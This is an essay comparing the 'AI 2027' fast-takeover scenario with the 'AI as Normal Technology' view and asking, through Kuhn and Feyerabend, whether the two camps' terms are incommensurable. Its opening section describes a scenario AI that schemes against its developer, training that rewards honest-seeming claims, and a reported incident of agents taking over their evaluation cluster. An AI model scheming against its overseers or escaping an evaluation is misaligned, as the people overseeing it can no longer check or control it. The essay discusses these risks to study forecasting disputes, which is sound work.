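# Do the two sides of the AI futures debate mean the same things? Incommensurability, shared terms and the scoring of predictions

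## The two camps and the complaint that they talk past each other

In April 2025, two long accounts of where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading appeared about two weeks apart. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, told a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and pass the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. The timing was a coincidence, but readers and journalists soon treated the two accounts as rivals.

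The fast-takeover camp thinks that automated AI research could soon produce systems able to take power from humans. The normal-technology camp expects AI to spread through society at the pace of earlier inventions. Members of the two camps have debated each other repeatedly and replied to each other in print, but they still don't agree on where their views differ.

### "AI 2027": the story runs through the laboratory

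*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that superhuman AI will change the world more in a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety research; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's material as a story.

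It begins with AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little supervision. In the scenario's version of 2025, agents bungle simple errands but save some programmers days of work, and a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses them for its own research. In this automated AI research, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and later choose which experiments to run. Because the work produces AI systems that are better at research, each generation speeds up the development of the next, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement.

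*AI 2027* quantifies the loop with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with its AIs as it would in a week and a half without them.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AIs can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solve well-specified coding problems fast; fail at simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
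| March 2027 | Outdo the best human coder, faster and cheaply ("superhuman coder") | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research; most human staff no longer help | 10 |
| September 2027 | Beat any human at AI research, copy for copy | about 50 |

The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 treats as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which the AIs do not speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. Diminishing returns also still apply. If human researchers would have reached them after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 reach them after 18 to 37 days. By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its best system at about 50 times human thinking speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only fiftyfold because the company lacks the chips for enough experiments. Even so, the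 scenario reaches artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027.

AI 2027 bases the early part of its story on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score successive AI systems. The most important one comes from METR, an organisation that tests leading AI models. METR estimated the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. If the doubling keeps getting faster, AIs in March 2027 can complete software projects that would take a person years, with 80% reliability. The authors admitted that they did not know what length would be enough for a superhuman coder, and they called their forecast far better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after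 it.

The danger comes from the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend. OpenBrain writes down its intended goals and trains its models on them, but it cannot check whether the training worked. Outside a narrow range of checkable tasks, the training process cannot distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest, and it rewards both. By September 2027 the leading system has its own aims and is willing to scheme against the company to achieve them. The scenario then splits into two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown".

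Very little of this depends on ordinary users. The public gets a cut-down model in July 2027, when the research loop is already running very fast. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a later reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project says that the adopters that matter most in its scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military.

### "AI as Normal Technology": the story runs through everybody else

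Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) meant the title of *AI as Normal Technology* as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. Economists class both as general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving, and lead to further inventions and reorganisations.

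Their causal chain has four steps: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations, laws and institutions adapt to it. The last step is often the hardest because many people have to change together. The two authors restated this in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They gave the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

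On this account, AI's benefits and harms arrive when people deploy it, and how fast laboratories improve it matters much less. Recursive self-improvement would not change that, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. For example, a model cannot get a drug approved or a hospital reorganised by redesigning itself.

The two sides disagree about why self-driving cars took so long to develop. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is because safety limits how fast each round of learning on real roads can grow. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to AI learning inefficiently from data, and sees no reason that AI must stay inefficient. This is an ordinary and rather good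 argument about how much of the delay came from poor learning and how much from caution, a factual question that both sides seem to understand perfectly well.

On safety, they think people can keep control of AI systems without first solving alignment. This view is largely separate from their economic argument, and they say a reader may accept the economic argument and reject the safety argument.

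They also reject the label of sceptic. They write in the AI as Normal Technology guide that their view could seem sceptical only inside the "Silicon Valley bubble", and they place their expectations about labour at the aggressive end of economists' predictions. They were puzzled when a wave of readers came over to their side after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. They had never claimed that capabilities would hit a wall, so a disappointing release did not support their view, just as a breakthrough would not count against it.

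### "What will the world look like in 2035?"

The AI as Normal Technology guide describes a recurring exchange. The AI 2027 authors ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. When asked about 2035, 2045, or whatever year the transformation comes, they decline to answer. The AI 2027 authors see the lack of concrete scenarios as a defect of the normal technology framework. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of scenario forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the AI 2027 worldview.

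The other side thinks the question is only fair. *AI 2027* complains that claims about the future are frustratingly vague. It gives dates and quantities, and invites others to state their disagreements publicly, so that people can judge years later who was right. It compares the exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan, which nobody expects to come true in detail but which raise questions that players would otherwise miss. People who think this way believe that an opponent who will not describe 2035 is refusing to have their views tested.

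"Meaningful" can be read strongly or weakly. On the strong reading, it implies that the question makes no sense within the normal-technology framework, just as "how far is it to the edge of the Earth?" makes no sense to someone who knows that the Earth is round. On the weak reading, it implies only that nobody could justify an answer, so writing one down is a waste of time. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons fit the weak reading better. They say that human and political choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. They also say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. Finally, they hold that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects, and they cite Kokotajlo's own record. They call his 2021 essay about the years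 to 2026 "eerily accurate" on the technology, but he conceded that it was not even directionally right overall on the social consequences.

All of that is about what people can know. A person can fully understand a question about 2045 and still refuse to guess, and if they answered the same question for 2027, they evidently understood it.

The complaint still stands, because the trouble goes beyond one question. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Alexander's long reply to their essay "mostly talks past us", and they declined to answer it point by point for fear of talking past him in turn. The reply treats recursive self-improvement as the key disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects the loop to begin within two to ten years of the reply and eventually produce models that make every "AI can't possibly do this" calculation moot. The project remarks that Narayanan and Kapoor treat the subject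 as a sideshow. They agree that they barely discuss it, because they think it settles little. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic".

Even so, the AI as Normal Technology guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. So there is at least one event that both groups would count as evidence against the normal technology view. By then the two groups were also drafting a joint statement, which they published in November 2025.

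### Where the camps stand in late 2026

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a firm date. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, meaning the single likeliest year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date with half the probability before it and half after, and it falls later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later possibilities. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for instance, was 2030. In a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

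In July 2025 the team moved its median about a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had since moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI for which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone had changed, so these dates are not exactly comparable with the older ones. In a later update, the project reported slightly shorter timelines again and somewhat more confidence in them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi disagrees with the project and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, which suggests that the project's own figure is 50% or higher.

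According to a Turkish newspaper report, Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, Kokotajlo sees about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029. He also puts the chance that the present course ends in catastrophe, including human extinction, at about 70%. Besides its forecast, his team now has a proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", to delay superintelligence until 2040 through international regulation.

The camp extends well beyond this team. Paul Christiano co-invented a standard method of training AI on human feedback and was until this year head of safety at the American government's main AI agency. In lectures republished in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks an attempt could come as early as 2027. Part of his evidence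 is the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the cluster that ran their evaluation.

On the other side, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) restated their position in May, before that hack. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. He accepted their economics: growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. But he rejected their view of the risks and wanted extraordinary government action, such as restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that such measures are costly and brittle, and that governments should instead work on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They also clarified a point that is easy to miss in the original essay, that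 slow diffusion protects jobs but doesn't prevent misuse, because an attacker has no organisation to retrain. The outcome of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

A day later, the two of them and three co-authors criticized Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916. Google had not released the prompt, code or logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing work. But the five co-authors acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

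Better agents are a direct input to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan see them as progress on the first step of a long process, and their view of the economy doesn't change. Are the two camps disagreeing about the same world in the same terms, or do they mean different things by "AGI", "control", "diffusion" and "takeover", a problem philosophers of science call incommensurability? And if one camp publishes dated milestones while the other declines to describe 2035, can anyone find out whose forecasts were better?

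## What Kuhn and Feyerabend meant by incommensurability

The word "incommensurability" comes from geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit, however small, fits into both of them a whole number of times. The width and length of a table 90 centimetres by 120 are commensurable, because 30 centimetres goes into the width three times and into the length four times. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable. Suppose some unit fitted q times into the side and p times into the diagonal, and take the largest such unit, so that p and q have no common factor. Pythagoras' theorem gives p² = 2q², so p² is even, which makes p even, say p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q is even as well. This contradicts the assumption that p and q have no common factor, so no such unit exists.

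People can still compare the two lengths as precisely as they like. The diagonal is between 1.414 and 1.415 times as long as the side.

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both described scientific theories as incommensurable in work published in 1962. Feyerabend had by then read some of Kuhn's unpublished papers. The two agreed on a good deal, but they did not mean quite the same thing by the word.

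### Kuhn in 1962

Kuhn's version of incommensurability grew out of his trouble reading Aristotle's physics as a graduate student in the 1940s. Some passages seemed to be nonsense, which puzzled him because Aristotle was an able thinker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the text suddenly made sense once he changed the meanings of a few central words. Kuhn had been reading "motion" in Newton's sense, but Aristotle used the Greek word translated as "motion" for many kinds of change, including growth and decay. A stone moving from one place to another was only a special case.

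In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn turned this experience into a general account. Scientists mostly work within a paradigm, a shared body of assumptions, methods and model solutions, and occasionally a revolution replaces one paradigm with another. Kuhn thought, for three reasons, that people on opposite sides of a revolution always talk partly at cross-purposes.

One reason Kuhn gave was that supporters of rival theories disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to explain why bodies attract each other. Newton's theory didn't, and many of them rejected it for that reason. After Newton's theory was accepted, physicists stopped treating the question as a scientific one, until general relativity answered it.

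Kuhn also thought that the two sides use the same words with different meanings, and often to refer to different things. A theory's terms get part of their meaning from one another, so changing the meaning of one term also changes the meanings of related terms.

Kuhn's last and most controversial reason was that people in rival paradigms work "in different worlds". An Aristotelian who looked at a stone swinging on a string saw a body struggling to fall, while a Newtonian saw a pendulum. Joseph Priestley saw "dephlogisticated air" where Antoine Lavoisier saw oxygen. Philosophers call such observations theory-laden because their description depends on the observer's theory. If every observation is completely theory-laden, neither side can point to a neutral fact to settle the dispute. Kuhn admitted in the book that he could not explain exactly what he meant by different worlds.

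Together, these differences make arguments between paradigms circular. In *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, Sirtes and Oberheim describe Kuhn's view that each group argues for its paradigm from within that paradigm, and that the argument has no force for anyone who refuses to do the same. Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, notes that Kuhn acknowledged some sceptics may never be persuaded. Many readers took this to mean that scientists change their minds for no good reason, and Kuhn spent much of his later career denying it.

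### Shared standards, weighed differently

Philosophers later distinguished two types of incommensurability in Kuhn's work. Taxonomic incommensurability occurs when two theories sort the same things into conflicting kinds, so the terms of one can't be translated into the other. Methodological incommensurability occurs when no shared rules determine which of two theories the evidence supports better. The two often occur together, but either could occur without the other. For example, people can agree on every definition and still disagree about how strongly a piece of evidence supports a theory.

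Kuhn later took a much more moderate view of how evidence bears on the choice between paradigms. In 1962 he wrote that in such a choice there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community", which seems to make agreement alone decisive. By 1977 he was listing standards that scientists on all sides share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He now claimed only that these standards guide the choice as values, without dictating it as rules would.

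Scientists who share values can still disagree in two ways. They may interpret a value differently. Sankey, in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*, gives the example of simplicity, which one person may take to mean ease of use and another an absence of complexity. Or they may agree on what each value means but rank them differently, which matters when one theory is more accurate and its rival is simpler. Similarly, two people buying a car can agree that price, safety and comfort all matter and reasonably choose different cars.

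This weaker claim is hard to dispute, and Sankey thinks it points towards a good account of scientific rationality, in which judgement settles some of the questions that people once expected rules to settle. But he objects that Kuhn never explained why anyone should trust those five values. The weaker claim also leaves limits on disagreement. Kuhn thought that accuracy came closest to being decisive, so a theory whose predictions keep failing is in trouble however its supporters rank the other four.

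### Kuhn's later version and the word "planet"

Kuhn spent the rest of his life working mainly on the claim about words, making it narrower and more exact. His final version starts from kind terms, which are words such as "dog", "gold", "liquid" and "planet" that sort the world into kinds. People learn many of these words in sets. Nobody fully grasps "liquid" without also grasping "solid" and "gas". They learn others together with a law of nature, as students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" by applying Newton's laws to examples.

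Kind terms follow what Kuhn called the no-overlap principle, under which two kinds may not share members unless one contains the other. All dogs are animals because the kind "animal" contains the kind "dog", but no dog is a cat and no gold is silver. The principle reflects how people use kind terms to predict behavior. If they call a lump gold, they expect it to behave as gold does, and if it could also be silver, the two words would give them conflicting expectations.

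A scientific revolution can break the principle. Kuhn's favourite example was astronomy, where Ptolemy put the earth at the centre and Copernicus the sun, and they classified the same bodies differently.

| Body | Kind in Ptolemy's astronomy | Kind in Copernicus' astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Planet | Star |
| Moon | Planet | Satellite |
| Mars | Planet | Planet |
| Earth | Not a planet; the body that planets circle | Planet |

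Mars is a planet for both Ptolemy and Copernicus, but the sun is a planet only for Ptolemy and the earth only for Copernicus. The two kinds therefore overlap, and neither contains the other. "Planets orbit the sun" is correct for a Copernican but incoherent in Ptolemy's vocabulary, where the sun is itself a planet.

Replacing Ptolemy's word "planet" with the list "the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter or Saturn" picks out the right bodies but loses what made them a kind. A Ptolemaic astronomer expected all seven to obey the same laws because they were planets. A Copernican thinks that no such laws exist, and that the list groups a star and a satellite with five planets. Nor can a Copernican add the old word to the new vocabulary as an extra kind, because anyone who used it as Ptolemy did would have to expect the sun to circle the earth.

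In the late 1960s and 1970s, Kuhn thought people understood a theory like Ptolemy's by translating it. According to *Kuhn on Translation* (2024), he held that scientists on either side of a revolution recognise each other as members of different language communities and work to become translators. He later withdrew this and said that they learn the other side's language instead. A child learns its first language without translating from anything, and a historian can learn Ptolemy's vocabulary in much the same way, through the examples in which Ptolemy's followers used it. The historian becomes bilingual, keeps the two vocabularies apart, and can say what each side would expect to happen without a sentence-by-sentence translation.

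Kuhn first applied incommensurability to successive theories, an old one and its replacement. By the 1990s he thought that branches of science existing at the same time could also be incommensurable, as neighbouring species become unable to interbreed, because each branch trains its members in different kind terms. But he insisted that the problem was local, affecting a small cluster of connected words. In his own example, Ptolemy and Copernicus used "planet" differently. Even so, an astronomer could calculate from either system where Mars should appear on a given night and check by looking, so the predictions could be compared.

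### Feyerabend's more drastic version

Feyerabend's account was radical from the start. He rejected the view, then standard among philosophers, that a good new theory explains an older one by logically implying it. Ernest Nagel, for instance, held that physicists could deduce the laws of thermodynamics, the science of heat, from the mechanics of molecules. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend replied that the deduction fails because the words change meaning from one theory to the other.

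"Temperature" was his main example. In classical thermodynamics, physicists define the ratio of two temperatures by imagining an ideal engine that takes in heat Q′ at the hotter level and gives up heat Q″ at the cooler one:

T′ : T″ = Q′ : Q″

They also require the ratio to be the same whatever working material the engine uses. Feyerabend pointed out that this definition and this requirement together imply the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out any engine that does work simply by cooling its surroundings. Anyone who uses "temperature" in the classical sense therefore accepts the strict law. In the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, heat fluctuates back and forth between temperature levels and the law holds only on average, so nothing in that theory matches the classical meaning of "temperature". On Feyerabend's account, physicists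 kept the word but changed its meaning.

He thought the same applied to everyday words. People once used "up" and "down" for absolute directions in space, so they worried that anyone on the far side of a round earth would fall off. In Newton's physics no direction is special, so "down" has to mean "towards the centre of the earth". The old usage contained a theory about the universe that its speakers had never stated.

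From this Feyerabend drew his strongest conclusion. If words take their meaning from a theory, then a prediction's meaning depends on the theory it is deduced from. An Aristotelian who says "the ball fell" means that an inner impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while a Newtonian means that gravity pulled it towards the earth's centre of mass. So "the ball fell", said by one, doesn't contradict "the ball did not fall", said by the other. Feyerabend later called such theories "deductively disjoint", meaning that the theories and their predictions have no logical relation to each other, whether of agreement or of contradiction. A person may use both vocabularies, but not in the same argument.

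This is hard to believe about a ball. If one person predicts that it will fall and another that it won't, most people will think at least one of them will be surprised. Feyerabend knew that his view raised a problem about testing, and he had an answer.

### How to test a theory against an incommensurable rival

Feyerabend argued that some theories can be seriously tested only once an incommensurable rival exists, and he used Brownian motion as his example. Tiny particles suspended in a liquid jiggle constantly. Observers had known this long before 1905, but nobody could say for certain what it meant for the theory of heat.

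According to the kinetic theory, molecules of the liquid strike the particle unevenly and push it about, so heat in the liquid keeps turning into motion. The jiggling particle is therefore a small perpetual motion machine, which the strict second law of thermodynamics forbids, so the law is false.

Feyerabend argued that physicists could not have discovered this with thermodynamics alone, because no instrument can make the necessary measurements. They would have had to follow the particle's exact path to find the energy it gained and the energy it spent pushing through the liquid, and measure the heat leaving the liquid precisely enough to show that the loss matched the gain. Physicists could see the particle moving under a microscope, but without another theory they had no way to recognise that the motion refuted thermodynamics.

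Albert Einstein supplied the way in 1905, when he used the kinetic theory to calculate how far a particle in Brownian motion should drift on average in a given time, which an observer can measure with a microscope and a clock. He wrote that if the predicted movement could be observed, classical thermodynamics would not hold exactly even for bodies large enough to see under a microscope, and that if the prediction failed, this would be a strong argument against the kinetic theory. Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed the prediction between 1908 and 1911. By 1913, as Sirtes and Oberheim recount, physicists on both sides had gradually accepted the molecular explanation. Even Wilhelm Ostwald, who had led the opposition to atoms, accepted that classical thermodynamics had limits.

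Kuhn had argued that scientists do best to stick to one paradigm until it fails on its own puzzles. Feyerabend concluded that science needs several rival theories at once, from a case in which the decisive evidence against a theory could not be recognized until someone worked out a competitor.

The test still needs something that both sides can agree has happened, and it isn't obvious what that could be if they give different meanings to every observation sentence. The philosopher Herbert Feigl raised this difficulty with Feyerabend, who acknowledged it in a footnote. Feyerabend dealt with it by separating what causes an observer to utter a sentence from what the sentence means. Nobody can learn what voltage is just by watching a voltmeter's needle move, but physicists who hold different theories of electricity can still both call out "five" when it reaches the same mark. He then imagined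 a robot with no senses but with a built-in theory and a description of the starting conditions. If the robot reacts to its surroundings as trained human observers do, the theory is a good instrument of prediction. This check compares behaviour, so nobody has to agree on what the words mean.

This concedes quite a lot, because Perrin and his opponents could agree on where a dot lay in the field of view and what the clock read, and that was enough to decide the case. It also suggests that the rivals had more in common than Feyerabend's phrase "no comparable consequences" implies. Physicists did not discard the old science afterwards. Leonard Ornstein proposed keeping the second law for large systems, where fluctuations rarely matter, and textbooks still do. Feyerabend could answer that "temperature" in those textbooks no longer has its old meaning, and he did say that the later, mixed theory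 used a different concept. But by then the difference in meaning did little to stop physicists from comparing the two theories.

### Which theories count

Feyerabend applied the idea to very few theories. We can test a generalisation such as "all ravens are black" by inspecting ravens, but to test Newton's theory of gravitation, physicists first have to derive more specific laws from it and then test those. Feyerabend called theories of this second sort universal. He held that only universal theories could be incommensurable, and only if their supporters took them as descriptions of reality and not just as tools for calculation. Sirtes and Oberheim say he usually kept to three episodes, the changes from the medieval theory of impetus to Newton, from classical thermodynamics to the kinetic theory, and from Newton to relativity. He excluded the change from Ptolemy to Copernicus, Kuhn's main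 example, because a theory of the planets isn't universal.

Forecasts about AI are far too narrow to meet that standard. A forecast that a system will reach a milestone by a given year is more like a claim about ravens than like Newton's theory, because people check it by waiting to see whether it happens. The economic and technical theories behind such forecasts are broader, but they don't redefine matter, space or time either.

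Feyerabend later loosened the restriction. In *Against Method* (1975) he applied the word to the change from the world of Homer's poems to that of the first Greek philosophers, and to frameworks of thought, perceptions and attitudes. Anyone who cites him to call two worldviews incommensurable has to rely on this later usage, which is much vaguer. By then he said that incommensurability was hard to define and could only be shown.

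### Do the two theories still disagree?

An early objection to the strongest form of incommensurability was that theories with no shared meanings cannot be rivals. No claim in one would contradict a claim in the other, so nobody would have to choose between them. Defenders replied that the theories conflict because they give incompatible pictures of what exists. But as Sankey observes, if two pictures conflict, some sentence describing one ought to contradict some sentence describing the other, and that requires some common meaning.

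Israel Scheffler gave a simpler answer in 1967. He drew on an old distinction between the sense of a word, roughly how it presents a thing, and its reference, the thing itself. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. If one astronomer says that the morning star has a moon and another says that the evening star has none, they contradict each other, whether or not they know it. Two people must refer to the same thing to disagree about it, but the words they use for it can differ in sense.

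Michael Martin added in 1971 that the match need not be complete. Two words can cover different ranges of things, and their users can still contradict each other about whatever falls under both. Ptolemy and Copernicus counted different bodies as planets, but both counted Mars. When a Ptolemaic astronomer says that all planets circle the earth and a Copernican says that none do, they cannot both be right about Mars.

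Reference can change too, as Kuhn and Feyerabend both said and "planet" shows. How far it changes depends on what determines a word's reference. If a description determines it, so that "planet" refers to whatever fits the current theory's account of planets, then every new theory could change what the word refers to. Many philosophers since Saul Kripke have thought that reference also depends partly on a causal history, in which people attach a word to samples in front of them and later speakers inherit it, even if they describe the samples wrongly. Neither account works alone, because the word "atom" has changed its reference over time, and pointing at a dog does not settle whether the word means dogs or animals. Sankey favours a mixture, and concludes that theories about the same domain will always overlap in reference at least somewhat. That seems right for bodies that people can point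 to. But when a word names something nobody has yet encountered, there are no samples, so its reference depends more on its users' descriptions.

### Kuhn's replies, and what Sankey thinks is left

Kuhn replied that most readers, including his critics, had misunderstood him to mean that incommensurable theories "could not be compared". The term comes from mathematics, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because they have no common unit, though their lengths can still be compared. Similarly, two theories may lack a common language in which someone could state both in full and compare them point by point. Most words keep their meaning through a revolution, so scientists can still use them to argue about the theories. Kuhn also allowed that an outsider can work out what users of a changed word refer to. Donald Davidson's objection that a wholly untranslatable language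 makes no sense does not apply, because Kuhn claimed only that some words fail to translate.

Sankey, in *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis*, accepts most of this. If incommensurable theories are ones whose content nobody can compare, he argues, there are few cases or none, because theories overlap in what they refer to. If they are only theories whose special terms resist exact translation, there may well be cases, but scientists can still understand both theories, compare them and choose between them rationally, and "one wonders what all the fuss was about". He concludes that nobody has established a case of incommensurability, in either sense, that should worry anyone. He doesn't accept Kuhn's encounter with Aristotle as one. In his view, Kuhn misunderstood a text and later understood it, which happens all the time, and incommensurability is Kuhn's explanation of the episode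 rather than something he observed.

Paul Hoyningen-Huene and Eric Oberheim, who also wrote the encyclopedia's sympathetic account, reply that Sankey criticizes a view neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend held, since both said that scientists can compare incommensurable theories by their predictions. This is fair to Kuhn but only half right about Feyerabend. He did think that scientists could use experiments to choose between such theories, but he also said that comparing them by content "was of course out".

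Sankey is right that incommensurability, at least in the form Kuhn ended up defending, doesn't threaten the rationality of science. But calling what remains of the idea "of little or no interest" is too harsh. People can waste a great deal of time when they use one word to sort the same things in conflicting ways without noticing, and Kuhn's later account explains why giving them a dictionary may not help.

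### Four questions for a disputed word

Kuhn's account and the objections to it suggest four questions to ask when two parties seem to mean different things by a word.

1. **Do the parties define the word through other words that they also dispute?** If they don't, a sentence of definition should clear things up. If they do, each definition moves the quarrel one word along. Nobody could have explained Copernicus' "planet" to a Ptolemaic astronomer without also explaining what he meant by "star", and what he thought orbits what.

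2. **Do the two uses sort the same cases differently?** The way to find out is to put concrete cases to both sides. Two definitions that sort every case alike do no harm, however different they look. If one use merely contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog", an added adjective will do. Taxonomic incommensurability needs more than that: kinds that partly overlap, with conflicting expectations attached to them.

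3. **Do the two uses refer to some of the same things?** If so, Scheffler's and Martin's point applies, and the parties can contradict each other about those things even while their definitions differ. If not, they may be defending two claims that are both true.

4. **Do the parties share standards of evidence?** They may share the standards and weigh them differently, which is the milder, later form of methodological incommensurability. In that case it helps if they agree on what would count before they see the result. Ludwig Boltzmann, who defended atoms, thought that a theorist's job was to build abstract models, and Ostwald thought such models futile. Perrin's measurements changed Ostwald's mind anyway.

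## The case that the camps hold incommensurable worldviews

The best case for incommensurability comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, although they never use the word. At the end of their essay, they describe their own position and the expectation of superintelligence as two worldviews. A worldview, in their sense, consists of assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence, epistemic tools (ways of finding things out), predictions and possibly values. These parts support one another, forming a "tight bundle".

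They illustrate this with their own case. They assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual theories of how inventions spread to apply, unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. They then look at how much people use AI and judge adoption slow, where the other camp judges it fast, and this judgment strengthens their original assumption. The fast-takeover camp reasons in a similar circle. People who expect AI to automate AI research see AIs improving quickly at research engineering and become more confident in that expectation.

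Both camps read new evidence in the light of what they already believe, as everybody does. This isn't irrational, but it means that more evidence may not bring them together. The AI as Normal Technology guide says that each side seems to be growing more certain about the speed of adoption as the data come in.

### Theses that seem too obvious to state

Many readers found the normal-technology thesis almost tautological, since a technology obviously has its effects when people use it, and laws, habits and organisations obviously shape that use. The two authors think it is worth stating because another worldview conflicts with it. They write in the guide that two worldviews can contradict each other even though each seems "tautological" to the people who hold it. The other camp can find its own central claim just as obvious. If a machine is better than every human at every cognitive task, including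 evading human control, people won't control it for long.

Kuhn described a dispute of this kind in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Around 1800 the French chemists Claude-Louis Berthollet and Joseph-Louis Proust argued about whether the elements in a compound always combine in fixed proportions. Proust said they do. Berthollet thought the proportions could vary, as they do in alloys, glass and salt water, which Proust classed as physical mixtures. No experiment could settle the dispute while they classified the cases differently, and Kuhn thought agreeing on a definition would not have settled it either. John Dalton's atomic theory later gave chemists a reason to prefer Proust's classification.

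The AI dispute would be like this if one camp counted every sudden AI-driven change as just unusually quick adoption, or if the other counted every AI that people manage to control as not yet superintelligent.

### Why a middle position is hard to hold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", warn that looking for a midpoint between the two views, as readers often do, may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The two views contain different accounts of how technology changes society. For example, someone might pick a midpoint and expect superintelligence in 2045. That person has to explain why it would take so long if AI research automates itself soon, as the fast-takeover camp expects, or why it would arrive at all if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

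The two authors add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong. A tight bundle of claims would have this effect. Suppose a view consists of six claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and the chance that all six are false is less than one in ten thousand, so anyone who holds the view should expect to be wrong about one or two of them. If all six depend entirely on one shared assumption, there is an 80% chance that they are all true and a 20% chance that they are all false.

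The actual bundles of views are looser than that. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and Derek Thompson accepted the economic arguments and rejected the safety ones without obvious incoherence, which looks a lot like a middle position.

The two camps also share some ground on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for resilience into four groups and hope that both camps can accept three of them, including transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes the promotion of open models, which anyone can download and modify. They think open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures and calls the two authors "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". It also denies wanting a ban on open models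 that leaves the companies' own models alone, so the disagreement over open models may be smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

### How much of this is Kuhn

Narayanan and Kapoor cite neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend in the essay, its notes or the guide. They write of a "normal technology paradigm", but they use "normal" to mean "like electricity or the internet", whereas Kuhn's "normal science" is the routine work that scientists do within a paradigm. The closest works in their notes are by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, on AI safety as a community with its own epistemic culture.

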